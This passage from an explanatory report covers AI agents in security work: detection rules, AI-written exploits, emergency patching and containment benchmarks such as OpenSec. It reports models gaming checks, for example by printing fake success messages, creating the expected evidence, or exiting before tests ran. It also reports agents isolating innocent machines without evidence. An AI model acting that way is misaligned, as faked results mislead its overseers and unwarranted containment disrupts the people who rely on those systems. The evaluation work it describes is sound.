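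The test was also easier than working from a threat report, because each prompt included the correct field names and some of the values to look for. An agent that starts from a report has to find these itself. The list of fields is approximate, since log contents differ between companies.

Only the company's own SIEM can show whether its logs have values for the fields a new rule uses. For each field, ordinary code can count how many of yesterday's records in the chosen log have a value. If the count is zero, the rule can't work as written. This check needs no language model and should usually take seconds.

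### Eighty rules for a 5G network

In InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*, the security architect Willem Berroubache reports that agents have written more than 80 detection rules for an unnamed mobile operator's 5G core, the systems that connect customers' phones to the network. The human work for each rule fell from about three hours to 15 minutes. The average time to detect an incident and the average time to respond to one each fell by about 40%.

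The figures come from the platform's own benchmark and the operator's incident records, and Berroubache states that no third party measured them. It is also unclear how mature the system is. InfoQ's article calls it a production pattern, but in CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (June 2026), Berroubache described what appears to be the same platform, at the telecoms company Orange, as still in active development during its rollout.

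The agents start from network activity that a simple statistical model has flagged as unusual, rather than from threat reports. One agent decides whether the pattern is new, and another writes a rule that would have caught it. The second agent is less likely to invent fields because it works from records the network has just produced.

A reviewer agent then decides whether to deploy the rule, following a policy written as code. In the sample policy that Berroubache publishes, a new rule goes live automatically if it puts little customer traffic at risk, can be undone, doesn't involve a sensitive part of the network, and comes from an agent at least 70% confident in it. A rule that can never fire would easily meet these conditions, because it disturbs nothing. A sample message between agents includes a request for test data with each rule, but the sample policy has no condition based on the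 test results. The sample policy is an illustration, and the real one may include more checks.

The same message gives the agent 90 seconds and sets a maximum false-positive rate of 0.5%. If that means 0.5% of normal events, a rule that examines a million events a day could raise 5,000 false alarms a day and stay within the limit.

The count of eighty rules measures output, and the article doesn't report how many real attacks the rules have caught or how many false alarms they raise. People check samples of the rules. Berroubache would now add a separate auditor to check whether each action had its expected effect, which matters more for a detection rule than the agent's confidence.

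### When the exploit code doesn't work

Reports often appear too late or leave out the details, so rule writers also work from exploit code. If the exploit is real and they can see what it sends to a server, they can write a rule to detect that traffic.

On 3 December 2025, developers disclosed React2Shell, a flaw in software that many websites use to build their pages. It let anyone on the internet run commands on a vulnerable server without logging in, and attackers were using it the same day. According to Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-55182*, about 145 public exploits appeared, most of which didn't trigger the flaw. Trend Micro doesn't say how many were written by AI. While companies hurried to install emergency fixes, their security teams also had to work out which exploits they could trust.

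**A broken exploit can make a vulnerable server look safe.** A team can test whether its server is vulnerable by sending it an exploit, but if nothing happens, either the server is safe or the exploit doesn't work. Trend Micro warns that fake scanners report vulnerable servers as "not vulnerable." Suppose half of a company's servers are vulnerable and only one public exploit in four works. A "not vulnerable" result from an exploit picked at random then lowers the chance that a server is vulnerable from 50% to 43%. The team could avoid this problem by first trying the exploit on a server it knows to be vulnerable.

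Some fake tools can steal passwords from the machine that runs them or send the attackers the team's list of servers to check. Trend Micro named four exploits and scanners it considered legitimate.

**A rule based on a broken exploit misses real attacks.** If a fake exploit sends its request to the wrong address on the server, a rule that looks for that address won't match the real attack. Working exploits can also mislead defenders. Many React2Shell exploits contained a particular JavaScript keyword, so some defenders blocked requests that included it. But the attack doesn't need the keyword, and Trend Micro saw numerous ways around such filters.

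A rule can depend less on the exploit if it detects what happens after the exploit succeeds. Several of the attackers Trend Micro observed made the web server start a command shell or a download program, which most web servers seldom do. A rule that detects this behavior would work however the attacker got in. Trend Micro published searches of this kind and warned that they would probably produce false positives, because some websites start other programs in normal use.

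### GreyNoise's two Cisco cases

GreyNoise, a company that records attack traffic from across the internet, had encountered the problem some months earlier. In *The PoC Pollution Problem* (h0wdy and hrbrmstr, 2025), h0wdy, who writes detection rules at GreyNoise, describes two examples from consecutive days.

The first case began with a request for a rule about a flaw in Cisco's network access software. The original research didn't make clear which of two catalogue numbers belonged to which flaw, so h0wdy searched GitHub and found exploits that seemed to fit. But these exploits contacted a different address from the one in the research, and the data they sent looked nothing like the published example. Researchers at VulnCheck cleared up the confusion, which h0wdy thinks could have taken a full day without them.

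The second fake turned up in recorded traffic, so somebody had sent it to a machine. The sender tried to upload a file to Cisco equipment using the same login token as the real attack, but at the wrong address. That address appears in the original research, in a code sample included in passing. Horizon3, which published the research, confirmed that the attempt would fail. The file would never arrive, and the script inside it mixed up two kinds of commands.

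A rule based on the wrong address would have fired on this traffic and missed the real attack. Worse, the alerts would have made the rule look successful. A rule based on the token could have caught both this traffic and the real attack.

This second case also weakens GreyNoise's recommendation to start from recorded attacks instead of published code. Recordings are better evidence of what attackers send, but not of whether it works. GreyNoise also advises comparing several independent exploits, which helps only if they are independent, because five programs that copied the same mistake will match. h0wdy and hrbrmstr identify AI-written code mainly by its style, such as polished documentation around code that doesn't run. Style is suggestive at best, and a rule writer needs to know whether the exploit works, regardless of who or what wrote it.

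### How often a "successful" exploit is real

In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI-written exploits only appear to work. They had language models write exploits for 20 known flaws in Java programs and retry with feedback after each failure. An exploit passed the first check if it ran without crashing and printed a success message. In some runs it also had to reach a point in the program that an analysis tool had marked as dangerous.

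Of 338 runs, 116 passed, but tracing the code each exploit executed showed that only 65 of the 116 had reached the flaw. So 44% of the apparent successes were false. The real share may be higher, because an exploit can reach the vulnerable line without doing any harm there.

A higher figure, 71.5%, also circulates. SecHub's *Hacking using AI-written exploits* attributes it to manual checks in the same paper, which it cites under an earlier title. The paper's current counts are better to cite.

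According to SecHub's summary, some of the fakes passed by printing the success message without touching the target. Others attacked a simplified copy of the vulnerable code that they had included themselves. In other cases, the exploit directly created the file that a successful attack would have produced. The models had found the easiest way to satisfy the check, much as the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack looked for how their test was scored.

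*PentestEval* (2025) found that some exploits written by older models referred to files, scripts or server addresses that don't exist. These errors are similar to an invented field in a detection rule, but they do less harm when the exploit crashes and reveals the mistake.

Having a second model read the exploit isn't a reliable check. In *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software* (2026), a model that judged whether proof-of-vulnerability tests were valid was right in at most 68% to 79% of cases, so two researchers checked each test by hand. Better automatic checks can reduce how much people have to review. The system in *AnyPoC* (2026) sent 82 candidate exploits to human review, while a comparison method sent 366.

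The team could catch all three tricks in SecHub's summary with little effort by running the exploit twice, once against a vulnerable copy of the software and once against a patched copy. A real exploit will succeed only against the vulnerable copy, while one that prints its own success message, attacks its own code or creates its own evidence will succeed against both.

### A quick test for a new rule

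A detection rule needs the same kind of paired test before it goes live: one known attack that makes it fire, and a stretch of normal activity that doesn't. The three curl rules show why neither half is enough alone:

| Rule | Syntax check | One test attack | A week of normal logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Passes | Fires | Silent |
| Invented field | Passes | Silent | Silent |
| No condition for curl | Passes | Fires | Thousands of alerts |

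To simulate the attack, an analyst can use curl to read a harmless text file on a test machine and wait for the alert. Testing on a machine that sends its logs to the real SIEM is better than pasting a made-up record into a test program, because an agent that invented a field in the rule would probably put the same field in the record. A live test also reveals a log that never arrives or a command-line setting that nobody turned on. For common techniques, the public library Atomic Red Team has small ready-made tests. For a flaw like React2Shell, the team needs an isolated vulnerable server and an exploit that has already worked on it.

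Running the rule on logs already in the SIEM tests it against normal activity and usually takes minutes. A week of logs is a reasonable minimum because it includes a weekend and any weekly maintenance jobs. If the rule matches nothing in that week and future weeks are similar, it will probably average fewer than three false alarms a week. When someone has to deploy a rule within the hour, testing it on a single day of logs will still show whether it would raise hundreds of alerts.

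Someone needs to check any matches before writing an exception for them. The logs are only presumed normal, and if the attack in the report began a month ago, one of those matches could be the intruder's activity.

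## Patching vulnerable software during an attack

A patch removes a software flaw, whereas a detection rule only alerts a company to attacks on it. If the software's maker has already published a fix, installing it is usually the quickest option. An AI agent may have to write the patch itself if no fix exists yet, the flaw is in the company's own code, or the company runs a version that the maker no longer supports.

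The agent usually works through these steps:

1. It reproduces the fault by running a proof of concept (PoC) against a copy of the vulnerable software.
2. It locates the cause. A crash report names the line where the program failed, but the mistake may be somewhere else.
3. It edits the code.
4. It rebuilds the program.
5. It runs the PoC again, which should now fail, and then the project's own tests, which should still pass. If either result is wrong, it revises the patch.
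6. It deploys the patch, or hands it to the people who run the server.

A proof-of-concept exploit (PoC) can stop working because the rebuilt program failed to start, even if the patch didn't fix the vulnerability. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) describes a patching system that sorts each run of a PoC into one of three results: reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. Timeouts and failed builds are inconclusive, so they don't count as evidence that the patch worked.

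The system also restores any PoC that the patching agent edits or deletes, since the agent could otherwise easily pass a test by removing it. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites a training run in which a model, asked to make all the tests pass, learned to exit the program before the tests ran.

Writing down how to build and test software before an incident can help an agent patch it. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026), an agent working on C and C++ projects stopped the exploit in 92% of cases when it had the project's build and test instructions, and in 72% when it had to work them out itself. The difference is only five bugs out of 25, but the instructions take a company little effort to write.

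### Plausible and correct patches

A patch is plausible if it stops the known PoC from working and passes the project's existing tests. It is correct if it removes the flaw and keeps the software's intended behaviour.

Iranmanesh and colleagues give an example from plexus-utils, a Java library that can unpack archives such as zip files. Each file in an archive has a name, and a malicious name can include `../`, which means "go up one folder". The library originally followed such names, so an attacker could write files outside the folder that was supposed to hold them. In 2016 the developers added a check, which looks like this in simplified form:

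```java
if (!file.getAbsolutePath().startsWith(dir.getAbsolutePath()))
    throw new IOException("Outside the target folder");
```

Suppose the program is unpacking an archive into `/tmp/x/target`:

| Name in the archive | Where the file would go | Before 2016 | 2016 patch | 2025 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt` | `/tmp/x/target/notes.txt` | Written | Written | Written |
| `../escape.txt` | `/tmp/x/escape.txt` | Written | Rejected | Rejected |
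| `../target_EVIL/f` | `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` | Written | Written | Rejected |

The 2016 patch blocks the reported attack, `../escape.txt`. But it still accepts `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which is outside the target folder, because `startsWith` only compares characters and that path starts with `/tmp/x/target`. The developers fixed this more than nine years later by adding a slash to the end of the folder's path before the comparison.

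The remaining hole was smaller than the original, because an attacker could write only to neighbouring folders whose names began with the intended folder's name. A server with folders called `uploads` and `uploads_public` would still have been at risk. People wrote the 2016 patch, and it would have appeared to work if they had rerun the original PoC.

A patch can also stop the attack but break something else. Le and colleagues describe a bug in `range()`, a function in the PHP programming language that produces a list of numbers or letters. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed PHP. One possible patch returns an error unless both values are text, which stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests. But it rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept.

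### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. For about 143 hours, seven teams' systems worked without human help on real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

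DARPA also reports an average cost of about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" could be any successful submission, such as an exploit or a verdict on a warning from another tool, so $152 is not the average cost of a patch. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. That overstates the cost of a patch, since the money also paid for finding the flaws and for several teams patching the same ones.

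The scoring favoured speed. A team earned six points for a patch submitted immediately and three for one submitted at the last minute, but lost only 6% of its score on a challenge if half its submissions were wrong. A company patching a live service would care much more about errors.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *SoK* and found that the share of correct patches varied widely between teams. The winner, Team Atlanta, got 83.8% of its patches right and Trail of Bits 79.2%, compared with 31.7% for Theori and 23.3% for Fuzzing Brain. Theori would have finished second without its penalty for wrong submissions.

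Slow builds were another problem. Team Atlanta's system allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and building the network analysis program Wireshark used up most of that. One of its agents could patch a particular Wireshark flaw in the laboratory, but the system ran out of time in the competition.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a working exploit and a crash report for each. For 53 of the 63 flaws, it produced a patch that passed every automatic check. Two reviewers then read the patches and found a correct one for only 33. Some of the wrong patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of iterations. One made an image library produce the wrong colours at edges, and another introduced a memory leak.

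The researchers spent about $340 on model use for Claude Code and a second agent. They also spent two person-weeks checking the patches by hand, which is more time than any team can spend on review during an attack.

### How newer models do

Newer models stop more exploits, but many of their patches still fail a deeper check:

| Researchers | Model | Bugs or runs where the patch stopped the known exploit | Deeper check | Failed it |
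|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | Review by hand | 20 (38%) |
| Le and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 | Developers' own tests | 38 (44%) |
| Le and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 | Developers' own tests | 33 (33%) |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99 | Attack by a second agent | 41 (41%) |

Le and colleagues evaluated the agent on 112 past bugs in 84 projects. The original developers had added tests when they fixed each bug, and the researchers hid these tests from the agent. A patch may block the attack but still fail these tests because it breaks a feature, as in the PHP example, or handles an input differently from the developers' fix.

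Le and colleagues argue that a patch that stops the proof-of-concept exploit but breaks part of a feature is worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance. That seems too strong for an emergency. If attackers are using one known exploit, a patch that stops it is worth having, even if a call like `range(9.9, '0')` fails for a day. But the team has to treat the patch as temporary, even though the agent will probably report it as a fix.

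In the test by Iranmanesh and colleagues, the second agent got past patches that had already blocked the first exploit. Some of its successes may have been the same attack in a new form, which would do just as much damage, so the 41% success rate is an upper bound on how often it found a different attack.

Other studies have found many incomplete patches. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,030 repair runs with GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, and confirmed 170 cases in which a patch passed its tests but left or introduced a security flaw. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) studied flaws in applications built around language models. On average, 72.3% of agents' patches passed the security tests or the functional tests but not both. Many of these patches checked the model's output for particular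 keywords that an attacker can often avoid.

Human developers also write incomplete patches. In a benchmark of 101 flaws, Iranmanesh and colleagues found 40 for which at least one attack still worked after the official fix. Agents therefore don't have to be perfect to match current practice, but a company can't assume that an official patch blocks every attack on a flaw.

### Attacking the patch first

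P2Patch uses a second agent to attack each patch. If the attack succeeds, the patching agent has to block the new exploit as well. This process runs for up to four rounds. In tests with exploits that neither agent had seen, the final patches blocked an average of 84.7% of the attacks that the official fix also blocks, compared with 78.1% for a single attempt by the same model without an exploit to test against. They also blocked 62.5% of the attacks that the official fix misses, compared with 42.1% for the single attempt.

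Much of the benefit on those missed attacks came from the first round. The whole process took a median of 26 minutes and cost $2.09 per flaw, compared with $0.45 for the single attempt. With GLM 5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to analyse the intrusion it suffered, the process took 37 minutes and blocked 92.1% of the attacks that the official fix blocks.

The team doesn't have to wait twenty-six minutes, which is a long time during an attack. It can deploy the first patch once the known exploit fails and the tests pass, while the second agent keeps attacking a patched copy. If that agent gets past the patch, the team deploys a second one.

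Fuzzing is a simpler check that runs the patched software on many varied inputs. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes fuzzing that starts from the original proof of concept (PoC) as a stronger guard than replaying the PoC alone. In DARPA's final, the Shellphish team fuzzed its patches for five minutes, and all the patches it submitted were correct. Zhang and colleagues caution that the team also filtered its patches strictly and that its result partly reflects which flaws it patched.

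It is less clear how well agents check their own patches in practice. A November survey of AI vulnerability research, also titled *SoK* (2026), dates the first cases of agents doing this without human help to October 2025, but most of the evidence comes from the developers of those systems.

### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

A correct change can still take a service down. Cloudflare runs a firewall that blocks malicious requests before they reach its customers' websites. In December 2025, its staff caused an outage through changes they made while improving the firewall's protection against the React2Shell flaw. No AI agent made these changes, and Cloudflare was not under attack.

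Cloudflare (2025) explains that the firewall could hold only the first 128 KB of a request for inspection, while many of the affected websites accept requests of up to 1 MB by default. Staff began raising the limit to 1 MB through a system that updates servers gradually. They then noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new limit. They turned the tool off because customers' traffic didn't depend on it.

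Cloudflare turned off the tool through a different system, which sends a change to every server within seconds. This triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years in an older version of Cloudflare's software, and the affected servers answered almost every request with an error. The outage lasted from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC and hit customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

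The staff had followed Cloudflare's procedure for switching off a rule, but nobody had used it on this type of rule before. They rolled out the larger change, which they expected to affect customers, slowly. A side task that looked harmless caused the outage. An agent would probably make such changes more often than a person, since it can complete many small steps in the time a person takes to do one. A company therefore needs to limit how fast any change can spread, including those that seem harmless.

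### Staged rollout, rollback and shielding

In a staged rollout, a change goes to a few servers first and to the rest only if those keep working. If Cloudflare had first turned off the tool on 1% of its servers, spread evenly across the network, the errors would have affected about 0.28% of its traffic. A network-wide alarm might miss such a small increase. The rollout system should compare the updated servers with the rest, which would have made the errors obvious.

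Automatic rollback undoes a change when errors rise, without waiting for a person. Cloudflare declared an incident at 08:50 after automated alerts, but didn't start reverting the change until 09:11. The revert took about a minute to reach every server, so an automatic revert at 08:50 could have ended the outage about 20 minutes earlier.

Rolling back a security patch restores the vulnerable version, so the team needs another way to hold off attackers in the meantime. It can use a firewall filter to block requests that resemble the exploit, or disable the vulnerable feature. Attackers found many ways around the filters for React2Shell, so a filter can help temporarily but doesn't replace the patch.

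A rough calculation shows when testing is worth the delay. Suppose an untested patch has a 10% chance of causing an outage, and half an hour of testing lowers this to 3%. If an outage causes 200 hours of work, testing saves 14 hours on average. Now suppose attackers have a 2% chance per hour of breaking into the unpatched server, and a break-in causes 1,000 hours of work. The half-hour delay then adds 10 hours on average, which is less than the 14 hours saved, so the team should test first.

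If the chance of a break-in is 5% per hour, the expected loss from the delay is 25 hours, and the team should deploy the patch at once. But if a filter stops four in five of those attacks, the expected loss falls to 5 hours, and testing is worthwhile again. Nobody knows these numbers precisely during an attack. The example mainly shows why temporary protection, such as a filter, should often come first. An agent can set it up while working on the patch.

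The firewalls that shield vulnerable software can fail too, and a company has to decide whether they then block traffic or let it through. Cloudflare's outage occurred partly because its software returned errors when something went wrong. In "Code Orange: Fail Small", the recovery plan it published two weeks later, Cloudflare (2025) plans for many of its systems to let traffic through instead, and to give some customers a choice. Letting traffic through keeps websites running, but if the firewall fails during an attack, the exploit gets through too.

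### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every input within stated limits, whereas tests and simulated attacks cover only the inputs that somebody tries. A computer can check each step of a proof, but writing one used to take experts years. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company and its partner Theorem report that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

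The proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data into these libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 MB. The proofs apply to a model of Linux on RISC-V, a processor type that few servers use. A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reported the first published proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the type most servers use.

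A formal proof is much stronger evidence than a failed exploit, but producing one is probably too slow for a patch written during an attack. The proofs are about compiled code, which changes with every edit, so someone has to redo at least part of the proof each time. They are also very long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a proof of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. For now, proofs are more useful before an incident, because a library that has one is less likely to need an emergency patch for a memory error.

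A proof also covers only the property someone chose to state. A proof that the program never crashes would miss the plexus-utils flaw, because the program runs normally while it writes a file to the wrong place. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes stating what the software should do. For plexus-utils, someone would have to define what it means for a file to be inside a folder. If they required only that the file's path start with the folder's path, the computer would accept a proof that the 2016 patch is correct.

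## Isolating machines and blocking accounts

A patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so responders also have to contain the intruder by isolating machines or disabling accounts. An agent can do either in seconds, before a person has finished reading the alert, but if it isolates the wrong machine, the business loses the use of it just as quickly.

### What each action interrupts

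| Action | What it stops | What it interrupts if the finding is wrong | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a user's sessions | An intruder using a stolen session | The user has to sign in again | Nothing to undo |
| Disable an account | All sign-ins to the account | The person's email and files, and any scheduled job that uses the account | Yes |
| Reset a password | Sign-ins with the old password | The same, until the user has the new password | In effect, yes |
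| Block a domain | Traffic to the attacker's server | Every employee and program that uses the site | Yes |
| Isolate a machine | Remote control, spread and data theft | Everything that depends on the machine | Yes |
| Stop a process or cut the power | Malware that is running | Unsaved work, and evidence held in memory | No |
| Wipe a disk | Malware stored on it | Any data without a backup, and the evidence | No |

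Reconnecting a machine or unblocking an account restores access, but it doesn't recover what was lost in the meantime, such as the sales a shop missed while its payment server was offline for an hour.

Some tools offer narrower actions that do less harm when they are wrong. Microsoft's Defender security software, for example, can either disable a user or contain one. Disabling suspends the account, while containing leaves it active but blocks its use on machines that Defender protects. Where possible, containment targets activity related to the attack.

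Cutting a machine's power or wiping its disk destroys evidence, so either step needs much stronger grounds than isolating the machine. Isolation usually leaves enough time to copy the memory and disk first.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose a machine is compromised with probability p. If it is compromised and the responder waits, the organisation suffers extra damage L. If it is clean and the responder isolates it, the organisation loses F. Isolating a compromised machine adds no loss here, since it would have to go offline anyway.

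The expected loss from waiting is pL, and the expected loss from isolating is (1 − p)F. The responder should therefore act when pL > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

p > F/(F + L)

Here are two examples with made-up losses, measured in hours of work:

| | Laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| F, loss from a wrongful isolation | 4 | 600 |
| L, loss from leaving an intruder on it | 240 | 900 |
| Isolate when p exceeds | 1.6% | 40% |

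A 10% chance of compromise is enough to justify isolating the laptop but not the server, even though an intruder on the server would do more damage. The right threshold depends only on the ratio between the loss from isolating a clean machine and the loss from leaving an intruder connected, so using the same threshold for every machine will be wrong for most of them.

A narrower action lowers the threshold. Suppose the agent can restrict the payment server to the few addresses it needs to take payments. If this causes only 60 hours of loss when the suspicion is wrong, and prevents 80% of the damage when it's right, the threshold falls to 60/(60 + 720), or about 8%. The agent could then justify acting on the 10% suspicion.

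Suppose a machine is compromised with probability p, isolating a clean machine causes a loss F, and an intruder does extra damage D during a five-minute check. If the check is always right, checking first has an expected loss of pD, while isolating at once has an expected loss of (1 − p)F. Checking first is better when p is below F/(F + D).

CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes suggests that an intruder has roughly a one-in-six chance of spreading in any five minutes. On that estimate, D is a sixth of L, or 40 hours for the laptop and 150 for the server. The responder should check first if p is below 9% for the laptop or 80% for the server, and otherwise isolate the machine immediately.

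Both figures depend on the attacker's speed. If an intruder can do all the damage in five minutes, D equals L and the server's figure drops to 40%. With a spy who has been inside for months, D is close to zero and checking first is almost always right.

Checking first can be worse than isolating the laptop at once if the check is unreliable. At a 5% probability of compromise, isolating at once has an expected loss of 3.8 hours, and a perfect check reduces this to 2 hours. But if the check misses 40% of compromises, as the simplest agent in ALERT-BENCH did with attack alerts, the expected loss is 6 hours.

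An agent's stated confidence is a poor substitute for p. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested language models on alerts from a simulated company network with 26 types of attack. The small models Canale trained for this task gave every answer 90% confidence. Two Gemini models had Brier scores, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, of 0.25 and 0.18. A model that always answered 50% would score 0.25.

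A security operations center (SOC) can use its own records to better estimate how likely the agent is to be right when it calls a machine compromised. The SOC can count how many of the last 200 machines that the agent called compromised on similar evidence actually were.

### OpenSec

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measures how agents use containment tools while an attacker is still advancing. The agent has at most 15 steps in each simulated incident, or episode. At each step it can search logs, read an email or alert, isolate a machine, block a domain, reset a user's account or submit its report.

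A second language model plays the attacker. It sends a phishing email, uses the stolen login, moves to another machine, opens data and tries to send it out. Fixed rules limit the model to moves that fit the scenario.

The scoring counts only what the agent does. An agent that recommends isolating a machine in its report but never uses the tool gets no credit for containment. Three of the measures matter here:

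- The false-positive rate is the share of episodes with at least one wrong containment action.
- The evidence-gated action rate is the share of containment actions that the agent took after retrieving trusted evidence about that target.
- Time to first containment is the step at which the agent first used a containment tool.

Barnes tested four models on 40 episodes each, then added four more. The results below come from Barnes's article *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), except for the fourth column, which divides the third by the second:

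| Model | Episodes with any containment (of 40) | Episodes with a wrong action (of 40) | Wrong action when it acted | Evidence-gated action rate | First containment (average step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 39.2% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | 23 | 77% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
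| GPT-5.2 Codex | 39 | 24 | 62% | 35.2% | 4.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21 | 18 | 86% | 26.7% | 10.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 37 | 93% | 72.2% | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 39 | 98% | 62.6% | 7.8 |

GPT-5.2 acted in every episode, at step 4.1 on average, and took at least one wrong action in 82.5% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until step 10.6 on average and had a false-positive rate of 45%. All the models found the real threat when they acted, but they also isolated or blocked innocent machines, accounts or domains. Barnes concludes that the models can detect attacks but lack restraint.

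GPT-5.2 repeatedly made the mistake of isolating the machine that attackers in these scenarios tend to move to, and it blocked harmless domains whose names suggested billing or human resources. It took 62.5% of its containment actions without first retrieving trusted evidence about the target. Barnes interprets this as a habit learned in training, which seems right, since the targets were reasonable to suspect but the model hadn't checked them.

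Sonnet 4.5's rate is lower partly because it contained nothing in 15 of the 40 episodes. In those 15, it investigated for 11 to 15 steps and then submitted a report, and the attacker reached the data-theft stage every time. Sonnet made a mistake in 18 (72%) of the 25 episodes where it did act.

Waiting longer also didn't make the models reliably more accurate. Kimi K2.5 waited as long as Sonnet 4.5 and took a wrong action in 86% of the episodes where it acted. GPT-5.2 Codex acted at step 4.3 and had the lowest rate, 62%.

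Looking at evidence didn't reliably prevent wrong actions either. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest evidence-gated action rate but took a wrong action in 37 of 40 episodes. The rate measures whether an agent retrieved trusted evidence about a target, not whether that evidence suggested the target was compromised.

Barnes suggests that the principles Anthropic has published for its models may explain Sonnet 4.5's caution. The newer results count against this, because two later Anthropic models had the highest false-positive rates of all eight.

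### How far to trust the OpenSec results

Every OpenSec episode includes a real attack, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would leave a harmless alert alone, which is the decision a SOC faces most often. The false-positive rate is the share of episodes in which the models contained something they shouldn't have. The article's opening wrongly describes it as the share of episodes that the models should have left alone.

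The rate also counts an episode with one wrong action the same as an episode with three. In the original paper, GPT-5.2 took an average of 1.23 wrong actions per episode and never more than three. Barnes writes that such models "exhaust the action space", but those numbers look more like one or two wrong guesses alongside the right action.

An agent gains 1 point for a correct containment action and loses 0.5 for a wrong one, with no penalty for missing a real target. This is like setting L to 1 and F to 0.5 in the formula above, so acting raises the expected score when p is above one third, ignoring a small penalty for each step. That threshold is too high for the example laptop and slightly too low for the payment server.

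According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the penalty for wrong actions is capped at 1 point per action type. After two wrong isolations, a third adds no further penalty and only uses up a step. The cap doesn't affect the false-positive rates, but it makes the total score a poor guide to which agent is safe to deploy.

Barnes also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, using this score as the reward. The trained model acted in 75% of episodes and made a mistake in 70%. It contained 47.5% of the real targets. Barnes now proposes rewarding an agent for gathering evidence before it acts, and adding a penalty for missed containment once the agent has learned to choose its targets.

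With 40 episodes per model, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 60% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 68% to 91% for GPT-5.2. The two models therefore probably do differ in this set-up, but small differences in the table may be due to chance.

The test set-up may matter more than the sample size. Barnes has published two sets of results for the first four models, each based on 40 episodes. GPT-5.2's false-positive rate was 97% in the paper and 82.5% in the article, while Sonnet 4.5's was 72% in the paper and 45% in the article. Sonnet was more cautious than GPT-5.2 in both, but neither set of rates can be treated as a fixed property of the models.

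The tests also limited each reply to 600 tokens. They left reasoning settings at their defaults, so Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did no separate reasoning before they answered. The instructions listed every containment tool with usage examples, which may have encouraged the models to use the tools.

There is no human baseline either. A tired analyst with 15 steps to stop a data theft might also isolate some uncompromised machines. The score also leaves out the benefit of acting early. In one episode Barnes describes, GPT-5.2 started containment before the attacker moved to a second machine, while Sonnet 4.5 acted after the attacker had reached the data.

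### Newer tests of agents as responders

Newer models have since replaced all eight in the table. In July, *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on ten compromised cloud servers. The agents received a copy of each server's disk along with its alerts, and had to report the intrusions and write a plan to fix them. They usually found problems that an alert pointed to but often missed intrusions that had raised no alert. No model found and fixed everything on any server.

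These agents wrote plans rather than acting on a live system, so the test can't show whether newer models have more restraint. It does show that an agent can contain the machine in the alert but leave the intruder another way in.

Canale's simulation from November compares automatic containment with human review on the same 73 attacks:

| | A person reviews every alert | The model acts on its verdict |
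|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

The model isolated a target when it was at least 80% confident that the activity was malicious. It took 16 actions a day, two of them against innocent targets, such as an engineer handling an incident. Raising the required confidence to 95% cut the total to 14 actions a day, 1.3 of them wrong. The share of wrong actions fell only from about 12% to 9%, as one would expect if the model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether activity is malicious.

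The model was three times as fast but contained about half as many attacks, probably because it could also close alerts it classified as harmless. A SOC could separate these two powers by letting the model isolate laptops immediately but sending every alert it would dismiss to a person. This would keep most of the speed but save much less of the analysts' time.

These numbers come from a simulation, and the human delays come from an assumed distribution of working hours. Canale doesn't report how often the human reviewers would isolate an innocent target.

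### Hostile text in the evidence

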